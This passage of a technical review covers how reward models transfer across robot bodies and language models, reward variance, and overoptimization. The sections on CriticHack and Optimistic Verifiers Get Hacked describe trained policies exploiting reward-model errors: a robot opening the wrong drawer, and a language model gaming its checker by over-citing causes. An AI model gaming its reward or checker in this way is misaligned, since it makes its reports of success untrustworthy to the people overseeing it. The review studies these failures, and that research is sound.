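| Plus a model trained on real robots | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Plus a model trained on videos from the simulator | 65% | 91% | 78% |

The overall gain from the model trained on real robots is 5 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The gain on the harder tasks is more convincing. Where both rewards eventually solved a task, adding the model made learning 2.1 times as efficient on average. Training on the simulator's own videos helped much more. But those videos matched the test in objects, lighting and camera as well as body, so the difference doesn't show how much of the loss came from the change of robot. The completion signal also limited the harm a wrong score could do.

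*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests a larger change of body. Its model learned how rewards relate to a task's state by training on 20 tasks with a simulated multi-fingered hand. It then constructed rewards for single-arm robots in a different simulator, without any trial data from them. Policies trained with these rewards succeeded 64% of the time at picking up a cube, 89% at opening a cabinet door and 80% at turning a faucet. The researchers chose tasks whose relevant variables the model already covered, so the result depends on a person checking that the old and new tasks have enough in common.

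If a reward model doesn't transfer unchanged, a few labelled recordings of the new robot may be enough to adapt it. *Grana* (2026) took reward models tuned to score one robot's assembly of a model aeroplane and gave them ten labelled recordings of a second robot. On 30 further recordings, with progress measured from 0 to 9, the root-mean-square error was 0.45 for Grana's model, 0.56 for Robometer, and 0.92 and 1.17 for two other models. Ten recordings take little effort to collect for one task, but needing ten for every task would remove much of the benefit of reusing the model.

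### RoboValue: the same tasks on different robots

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its benchmark has 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. In simulation, a pair of UR5e arms replaces the standard robot, an ARX. In the real world, an ARX replaces the standard robot, AgiBot's Genie02. People operated the robots remotely to record successes, failures, repairs and different ways of completing the same task. A separate set of recordings keeps the standard robot but changes the lighting, clutter and appearance of the scene.

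The table shows results for GPT-6.1 Sol (a general-purpose model from OpenAI), Flora (a model trained to grade robot tasks against a rubric) and Robometer. In each cell, the first number is for the standard robot and the second for the substitute. Higher is better except in the row on locating errors.

| What the benchmark measures | GPT-6.1 Sol | Flora | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a success ends with a higher score than a failure | 90.4 → 90.3 | 90.0 → 91.5 | 81.3 → 85.4 |
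| Whether the score rises during a success | 98.5 → 98.6 | 94.2 → 93.4 | 86.1 → 86.8 |
| Whether it also falls when the video runs backwards | 96.2 → 96.5 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 89.4 → 90.0 |
| Whether it keeps rising when the scene looks as it did earlier | 89.8 → 78.0 | 90.5 → 81.9 | 2.4 → −7.6 |
| How often the right instruction beats those for other tasks | 70.4 → 74.1 | 81.6 → 82.3 | 82.0 → 79.5 |
| How often it beats four slightly altered versions | 46.7 → 38.4 | 69.5 → 68.4 | 29.3 → 28.6 |
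| Error in locating when something went wrong, as a share of the video | 29.7 → 27.8 | 25.5 → 24.6 | 29.8 → 35.1 |
| Whether the score changes steadily, without reversals or long flat stretches | 19.0 → 16.5 | 24.7 → 22.6 | 18.2 → 15.5 |

The second, third and fourth rows are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 0 means no relationship between the score and progress. Three other measures test whether a model can identify the current step, whether its score responds correctly to failed and successful repairs, and whether a step receives the same credit when the order of steps changes.

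On the substitute robots, the models' ability to recognize success held up well, but their ability to track earlier progress did not. If the robot has to put three cups on a shelf, the scene can look much the same after each cup, so a model has to keep track of how many are done. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 12 points on this measure, Flora lost 9, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 52.2 to 40.4. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora lost almost nothing when the scene changed but the robot stayed the same, which suggests that the new body, or the way it moved, caused the drop.

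The small rises in the table mean little, because each robot has its own recordings. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models without giving them a demonstration, and 13 were better at separating success from failure on the substitute robot. The substitute robots' failures probably happened to be more obvious, since an unfamiliar body is unlikely to make a task easier to judge. The benchmark has 2,792 test recordings, or about 27 for each task and setting, and each measure uses only some of them. One model's score for tracking earlier progress rose from 39 to 81 on the substitute robots, which shows how much the choice of recordings can matter.

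The same caution applies to the losses, though 12 of the 17 models got worse at tracking earlier progress. Recording the same successes and failures on both robots, matched for difficulty, would give a clearer answer.

These 17 models had no special training on the standard robots, so for them the substitute is just another robot. The ARX is the standard robot in one half of the benchmark and the substitute in the other. A stricter test of transfer to a new body gives a model one demonstration of each task by the standard robot and then tests it on the substitute. ProcVLM, a small model that adapts to each task in this way, remained good at recognizing success (83.0 on the standard robot and 84.0 on the substitute). But its scores fell from 59.7 to 48.5 for picking the right instruction over those for other tasks, and from 91.4 to 86.4 for tracking progress during successes. Some of what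 it learned from the demonstration seems to have been specific to the robot.

Changing the scene lowered scores more than changing the robot did. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 13 became worse at separating success from failure in the altered scenes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 83.2 to 72.3, although it had improved slightly on the substitute robots. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that XIRL transferred better to a new agent than to differently coloured blocks.

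### Reading the instruction

RoboValue's test of altered instructions shows a larger weakness. It measures how much a model's score rises over a video of a successful attempt under different instructions. The correct instruction should produce the largest rise. Robometer picks the correct instruction 82% of the time when the wrong ones come from other tasks, but only 29% of the time when there are four wrong ones that each change one detail of the correct instruction.

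The 29% counts only cases where the right instruction beat all four alternatives, and picking one of the five at random would succeed 20% of the time. The results for each kind of change, where guessing would give 50%, are less dramatic, but they show which kinds cause problems.

| Detail changed | GPT-6.1 Sol | Flora | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 61.2% | 80.8% | 54.3% |
| Action | 94.1% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
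| Placement | 86.9% | 88.2% | 71.0% |
| Constraint | 90.6% | 99.3% | 72.2% |

When the robot puts a mug in the sink, Robometer scores "put the mug in the sink" higher than an instruction that names a different object barely more often than chance. GPT-6.1 Sol does similarly poorly, partly because it gave both instructions equal scores in 11% of cases, which the test counts as errors. This weakness may help explain why, in *CriticHack*, training on Robometer's scores made a robot open the wrong drawer more often.

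Robometer's training probably contributes to the problem, because its mismatched examples come from different tasks, so a model can often reject them without checking every detail. Flora, which trains on partly completed tasks and explicit requirements for each step, does much better. Liu and colleagues suggest training on examples that keep the video fixed and change one requirement in the instruction. These should be fairly easy to make, since they need new text but no new robot recordings.

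For the robots tested so far, reading the instruction is a larger problem than the change of body. Robometer's score on the altered-instruction test fell by less than one point when the robot changed, so closing that gap would still leave it failing about 71% of the time. Flora's score fell by one point with the new robot, but it already failed about 30% of the time on the standard one. GPT-6.1 Sol is a partial exception, because its score fell by 8 points with the substitute robots, though it failed more than half the time even without them.

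### Judging a new body and training one

RoboValue tests whether models can judge recordings, but does not train policies on their scores. The recordings also come from human operators, whose mistakes may differ from those of a policy searching for a high score. A reward that ranks videos more accurately doesn't always train a better policy. In Mattson and colleagues' results on 400 videos of the unseen medium stick, XIRL trained on mixed demonstrations ranked 75% of pairs correctly and the version that grouped videos by quality ranked 71%, but the second reward trained a far better policy.

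The bodies were also fairly similar. All of RoboValue's robots have two arms, so the benchmark can't show how a model would score a one-armed robot that does the task in a different order. Another of its measures gives some reason for concern. It compares the credit a model gives the same step in different valid orders, with a score of 100 if the credit never varies and 0 if it typically varies by as much as the credit itself. Robometer averaged 32 on the standard robots, and scored only 2 on a task that involved laying out a tea set.

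Uneven credit would do limited harm to a policy trained on changes in the score, because the intermediate scores cancel over a whole attempt, as in potential-based shaping. It could do more harm if a designer uses the scores to choose clips for a robot to imitate, since the model might favour clips that follow an order suited to a different body.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, call for evaluations that better describe the gap between bodies. A useful one would be a relearning test that gives a one-armed and a two-armed robot the same tasks, objects and cameras, and uses a video reward model trained on neither robot.

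## One reward model for many language models

Language models should be the easiest case for reusing a reward model. They have no bodies, and they all produce text, so a reward model that scores answers to prompts can score answers from any of them. Developers also publish many reward models. If RLHF were fully modular, someone with a new language model could simply train it with the reward model that has the best benchmark score.

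### Picking answers and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models and tests whether a high score on it predicts good results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit if it scores the only correct answer highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

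The checks used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. A developer who needs a reward model to pick the best of several answers can therefore use the benchmark to choose one with some confidence.

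Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train separate copies of the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All 17 reward models had about 8 billion parameters and divided text into the same tokens as the language model, because different tokens would have complicated the training. The last two columns of the table average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

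| Reward model | Number | Benchmark score | Result of picking from 16 answers | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

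The policy averaged 54.1 before training. Training with the nine reward models in the top row raised this by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the reward models' benchmark scores made almost no difference. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. A version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same kind of data reached 60.3, so training seems to level off at about that score once the reward model is reasonably good.

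The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks, but training on them raised the average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of them had the same preference data and training settings as two of the Tulu-based reward models, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the policies trained with those two. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

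This mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were both trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. A reward model from an unrelated family might do even worse, but these experiments don't test that. Reward models built on a model from a later stage of Tulu's training worked about as well as those built on the policy.

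Mismatched prompts had a milder effect. The policy reached 58.5 with a reward model trained on prompts from a different dataset, and 60.4 with one that had the same settings but was trained on both datasets.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This might pull a policy towards another model's style, but the effect seems too small to explain the whole drop. They advise developers to "take the recipe" for a good reward model and repeat it on their own language model, which would reuse the human judgements but not the reward model.

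### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Picking answers only requires the right order, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals

½ × E[(score of one answer − score of another)²]

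where E averages over pairs of answers drawn independently from the policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reward model correctly scores 0 and 1. If a policy gives each answer half the time, the reward variance is 0.25. If it gives the good answer only 1% of the time, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times lower, even though the reward model is just as accurate.

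Low variance slows learning because of how training changes the policy. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer, training without a KL penalty pushes that number up or down by

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

The push on the good answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the policy that gives that answer half the time, but only 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099 for the policy that gives it 1% of the time. A policy that already gives the good answer 99% of the time has the same low variance but very little left to learn.

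The reward model can also cause low variance. It might score the policy's two usual answers 0.50 and 0.51, and give scores near 0 and 1 only to answers the policy almost never produces. It could then rank every pair of answers correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

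They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum 10 times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, but the proof assumes very small training steps, each calculated exactly.

They also proved that, for the simplest kind of policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train on. Training can be much faster with a reward model that gets nearly every comparison wrong, as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest.

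Which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes gives A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The opposite is true for a policy that sometimes gives B but almost never A, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both policies.

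In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training answers that came from the policy. The policy was a version of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, with ArmoRM for comparison.

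| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half the policy's, half other models' | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

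After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and the squeezed one was designed to be accurate but slow. Still, for the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could improve the policy more than training on ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM's scores were the true reward. The advantage was only in speed, since with longer training on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

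Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies on four public reward models. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the policy. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers.

Low score variance might explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models picked good answers but worked poorly for training policies. They picked from answers by the same Tulu model that training started from, so they could evidently rank its early answers. At least two explanations remain: their scores may have been too close together on the training prompts, or may have become less accurate as training changed the policy's answers. Measuring variance and accuracy throughout training could help distinguish these explanations.

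### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error in a reward model can even make training faster when a policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 49%, and all other answers are worth −1. The policy's average score is then about −0.1.

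By the same rule as before, training pushes the mediocre answer up by 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.44 and the best answer up by 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, so the policy moves towards the mediocre answer. Once it gives that answer nearly every time, the reward variance is close to zero and progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the push on the best answer would rise to 0.02 and training would push the mediocre one slightly down. Shang and colleagues proved that, for simple policies, avoiding the mediocre answer can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

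Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives. A wrong score below the policy's average is usually harmless too, unless it belongs to the best answer. Scoring a bad answer too high is harmful even when the best answer still scores higher, because the policy can get stuck giving the bad one.

The effect of a reward error depends on the policy's starting probabilities, so the same error can help one language model and hold back another. Shang and colleagues found a similar effect with rewards that a program can check. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to meet two requirements in each answer, one of which might be to start with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each requirement, while the other gave credit only for meeting both.

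When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, half credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the requirements were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases only half credit worked, so even this pattern is not a reliable rule for designing rewards.

### Different model families, the same reward models

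Shang and colleagues also ran one of the broader tests of reuse, to see whether a reward model's accuracy could predict how much it would improve each policy. They trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the same 13 reward models, and ran each combination three times. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward.

Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of the gain in true reward. An adjusted measure, which ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, usually did better. But the correlation with the gain was below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. A developer with a new language model would therefore probably need to try several reward models, which makes reuse less convenient.

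In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that differ between people. They used each of six reward models from the Skywork and InternLM2 families to train a small Qwen policy. The rank correlation between the reward models' scores on the new benchmark and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

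The correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only six reward models. Ma and colleagues call it strong and argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy score comes from roughly a thousand comparisons, but that only makes the individual scores more precise. The correlation for picking the best of 16 answers was lower, at 0.26, so the benchmark's success at predicting good picks in Malik and colleagues' tests may not extend to personal preferences.

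Another off-the-shelf option is to use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared such a judge with one trained for the purpose, with judges and policies of 4 billion parameters each. When the judges gave only an answer, the policy trained with the specialized judge reached a peak rating of 961, against 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the specialized judge's policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was rated 542. Training the judge raised the peak in both cases, but with reasoning judges, keeping that advantage depended on stopping training before the policy's rating fell.

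Some evidence supports Malik and colleagues' advice to reuse the recipe, though it may not work equally well on another model family. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applied a training method tested mainly on Qwen models to Google's Gemma 3 4B. Starting from a version of Gemma that had learned to imitate demonstrations, the method raised the win rate against Google's chat version from 50.1% to 61.8%. The gain was concentrated in answers for children, and the method made little difference when it started from Google's chat version.

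### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model can also stop working well for the policy it was made to train. It usually learns from comparisons of the reference policy's answers, but training leads the policy to produce answers unlike those. The reward model's scores may then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons of the old answers may not solve this. If a reward model can't match human judgement everywhere, training will make it fit the old answers as well as possible, even if it then fits the new ones badly. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one part of a curve can be far off elsewhere.

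People could compare new answers, but this takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble what the policy now produces. For a comparison between answers A and B, the weight is

[current policy(A) × current policy(B)] / [reference policy(A) × reference policy(B)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to give A and twice as likely to give B, the comparison counts six times. If it is half as likely to give each, the comparison counts a quarter as much. The method then works in stages:

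1. Train a reward model in the usual way, and train the policy on it.
2. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the new weights.
3. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the end of the previous stage.
4. Repeat the second and third steps if needed.

The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so the raw weights can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues reduce this range partly by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and makes the correction very mild.

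They tested the method on summarization and chat, with another reward model simulating human judgement. The table shows how often this reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer from the dataset. The last column gives the results after two rounds of reweighting.

| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
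| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary RLHF in all six cases, by a wide margin for summaries and a narrow one for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the judgements for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

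Much of the gain may come from moving the starting point of the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. In a single-run summarization test with Pythia 1B, ordinary RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one round of reweighting and 71.7% with two. Just weakening the penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

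Each policy in these experiments had a reward model trained on its own early answers, so the results don't show whether reweighting could adapt a reward model to a different language model. The formula would still apply, but the designer would need to know how likely the original policy was to give each old answer. These probabilities are difficult to get for public datasets, which often mix answers from many models.

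Large weights also make the estimate less reliable. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, weights up to 10 times larger require about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. For two unrelated language models, the old data might contain few answers that the new model would plausibly give.

### Saving labels with imperfect reward models

An imperfect reward model can still help a developer decide which answers people should compare. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has several existing reward models of unknown quality and wants to collect as few human comparisons as possible. The old reward models only influence which answers people see, and human judgements still determine what the new policy learns.

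The idea relies on the KL penalty. Without it, a policy could earn almost the maximum reward by always giving the second-best answer, and comparisons of its answers would provide no information about the best one. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many answers, and any policy that performs nearly as well must also give those answers reasonably often. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend collecting comparisons from whichever available policy performs best. This could be a policy trained on an old reward model or on the human comparisons gathered so far.

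They proved that if one of the old reward models is good, how efficient learning is early on depends on the number of old reward models, and much less on how complex the policies are. The guarantee may be weak in practice, because one factor in it grows roughly as exp(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million.

The practical version of the method estimates how often each candidate policy beats the one in training. It collects answers from the strongest candidate, or from the policy in training if no candidate is better, and then uses DPO to update the policy in training. Huang and colleagues tested it on news summaries with T5-small, a language model with only 80 million parameters. A larger reward model simulated human judgement. The imperfect sources were two formulas that measure similarity to an expert's summary and two larger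 T5 models whose probabilities served as scores.

After three rounds, the policy won 54.0% of comparisons against one trained without the old sources, 53.3% against one that relied only on the worst source, and 50.6% against one that relied only on the best. By the third round, the method had gone back to collecting the policy's own answers because none of the sources could improve on them.

These gains are small, but the method did about as well as relying on the best source, even though the best source wasn't identified in advance. But the main results are win rates, which don't show how many labels the method saves. Measuring that would require counting the comparisons each method needs to reach the same quality.

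## Policies that exploit the reward model

When a policy is trained to raise a reward model's score, the most dangerous errors give bad behaviour too much credit, because training pushes the policy towards that behaviour. Errors that give too little credit can do less harm. In one test in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), random errors made an automatic checker too harsh, and the policy trained on it ended up better than the checker's scores suggested.

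Freezing a reward model and sharing it among many policies increases the risk. Nobody corrects the model's errors, and training each new policy searches for them again. An error that raises one policy's score may also raise the others', because the same model scores them all. That last claim is an inference. The closest evidence for it comes from *CriticHack*, in which Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on the reward model Robometer. The same kind of failure became more common in all 13 drawer-opening runs that started from either of two policies. But both policies had the same basic design and did the same task, so the result is weak evidence about very different policies.

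### The overoptimization curve

The classic measurements of this problem come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters because human judges would have been too expensive. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those comparisons. Policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. As training continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

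If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Picking the best of n answers: gain = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

Here a measures how quickly the score improves at first, and b how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 when picking the best of n answers. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks at about 148 answers and disappears at about 24 million. These values of a and b are invented, but the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

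Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, while policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for reusing a reward model with different policies, though only two policy sizes were tested. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

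Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true quality. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then selecting for a higher score raises true quality by half as much as the score, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

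*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization curve in DPO and similar methods, which keep the learned model of intent inside the policy instead of training a separate reward model. The paper fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model learned from M comparisons. In their simplified model, the average gain is at most

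σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread in true quality between answers, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. About 2pM of those 2M answers suit the prompt, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log m) above average when m is large.

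More data therefore raises this limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the scaling law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains. A frozen reward model was trained on a fixed number of comparisons, so at some point further optimization stops helping and may do harm.

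### What robot reward models wrongly credit

In robotics, a reward model can also be wrong about what happened, because it has to infer this from video. RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in Liang and colleagues' survey, tests this inference with 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. Annotators marked when each requirement of a task was met or stopped being met, and whether each camera showed enough to judge.

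The 27 evaluators include specialized robot reward models and general-purpose VLMs. Four groups of videos test them on cases where the robot's behaviour or the camera view could be misleading.

| Case | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Some models scored many such failures as highly as typical successes |
| Broken requirement | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | Every specialized model missed at least half of the resulting setbacks |
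| Lost achievement | The robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf over | Models did better here than with other setbacks, but some missed most losses |
| Hidden view | The camera doesn't show whether the task is done | Nearly every model got worse, and none could report that it couldn't see |

For the first two cases, Liang and colleagues counted how many failed attempts scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. At least half did with three of the models, but few did with Robometer, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora. General-purpose VLMs often detected when a robot dropped something, but they lowered their scores after a wrong placement barely more often than at other times. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

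No model tracked setbacks reliably. The table shows how well several models detected them from one camera. "Pairs" means the VLM compared two frames at a time, and "whole video" means it received frames from the entire attempt in order.

| Model | Real setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
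| Flora | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% |

Tests of whether scores rise during a success miss this weakness, because a score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result. In the shelf example, the robot knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and two of the nine models shown gave higher scores at the end than before the accident.

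Final scores were much better at comparing whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora and a third model picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, while random picks would succeed less than half the time. Even for RoboReward, which missed nearly every setback, the tenth of attempts it scored highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

### CriticHack: opening the wrong drawer

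*CriticHack* shows what a policy learns from a reward model's mistakes. RRM-Bench-1K can't show this because it tests reward models on recordings. In *CriticHack*, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Luo and colleagues read the outcomes directly from the simulator, so a misleading score from the reward model couldn't affect how an attempt was classified.

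The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

| Source of reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
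| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Given the contrast with the simulator's signal, the task and the training algorithm are unlikely to have caused the problem. Three more runs with Robometer and three with the simulator's signal showed a similar contrast. Under the published recipe for Robometer, an attempt ends when the model's output indicates success. In a related set of recordings, this rule would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

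The fault also appeared on a physical robot. The team ran the starting policy and three policies from each kind of training on a Franka arm, without further training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. Success also rose after training on Robometer, from 10.8% to 17.5%.

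Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning of this fault. The usual measure is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For the starting policy this was 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer separated those from successes with a figure of 0.914:

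(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and rescored the same videos, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. RoboReward made the same mistake.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports a similar fault in a language-model experiment. A model that had learned to exploit its checker cited too many possible causes, and it continued to do so with five new sets of rules. It found nearly all the true causes, with a recall of 0.965, but it never had the best precision. A score combining recall and precision hid this fault and made the model look competitive.

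### How training turns failures into different failures

Both outcomes can become more likely because the exact solution to the RLHF problem multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(score / β) before rescaling. Suppose the robot starts with roughly the drawer policy's results. For simplicity, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same invented score, and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Before | Score | Multiplier | Before × multiplier | After |
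|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the robot opens the wrong drawer far more often after training. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score well above the pre-training average of 0.38. Most of the starting policy's attempts achieve very little, so training shifts probability from those attempts to both of the higher-scoring outcomes.

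Weak optimization makes an outcome more common exactly when its average score is above the policy's overall average. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work used the same condition to explain why RLHF can make language models more sycophantic.

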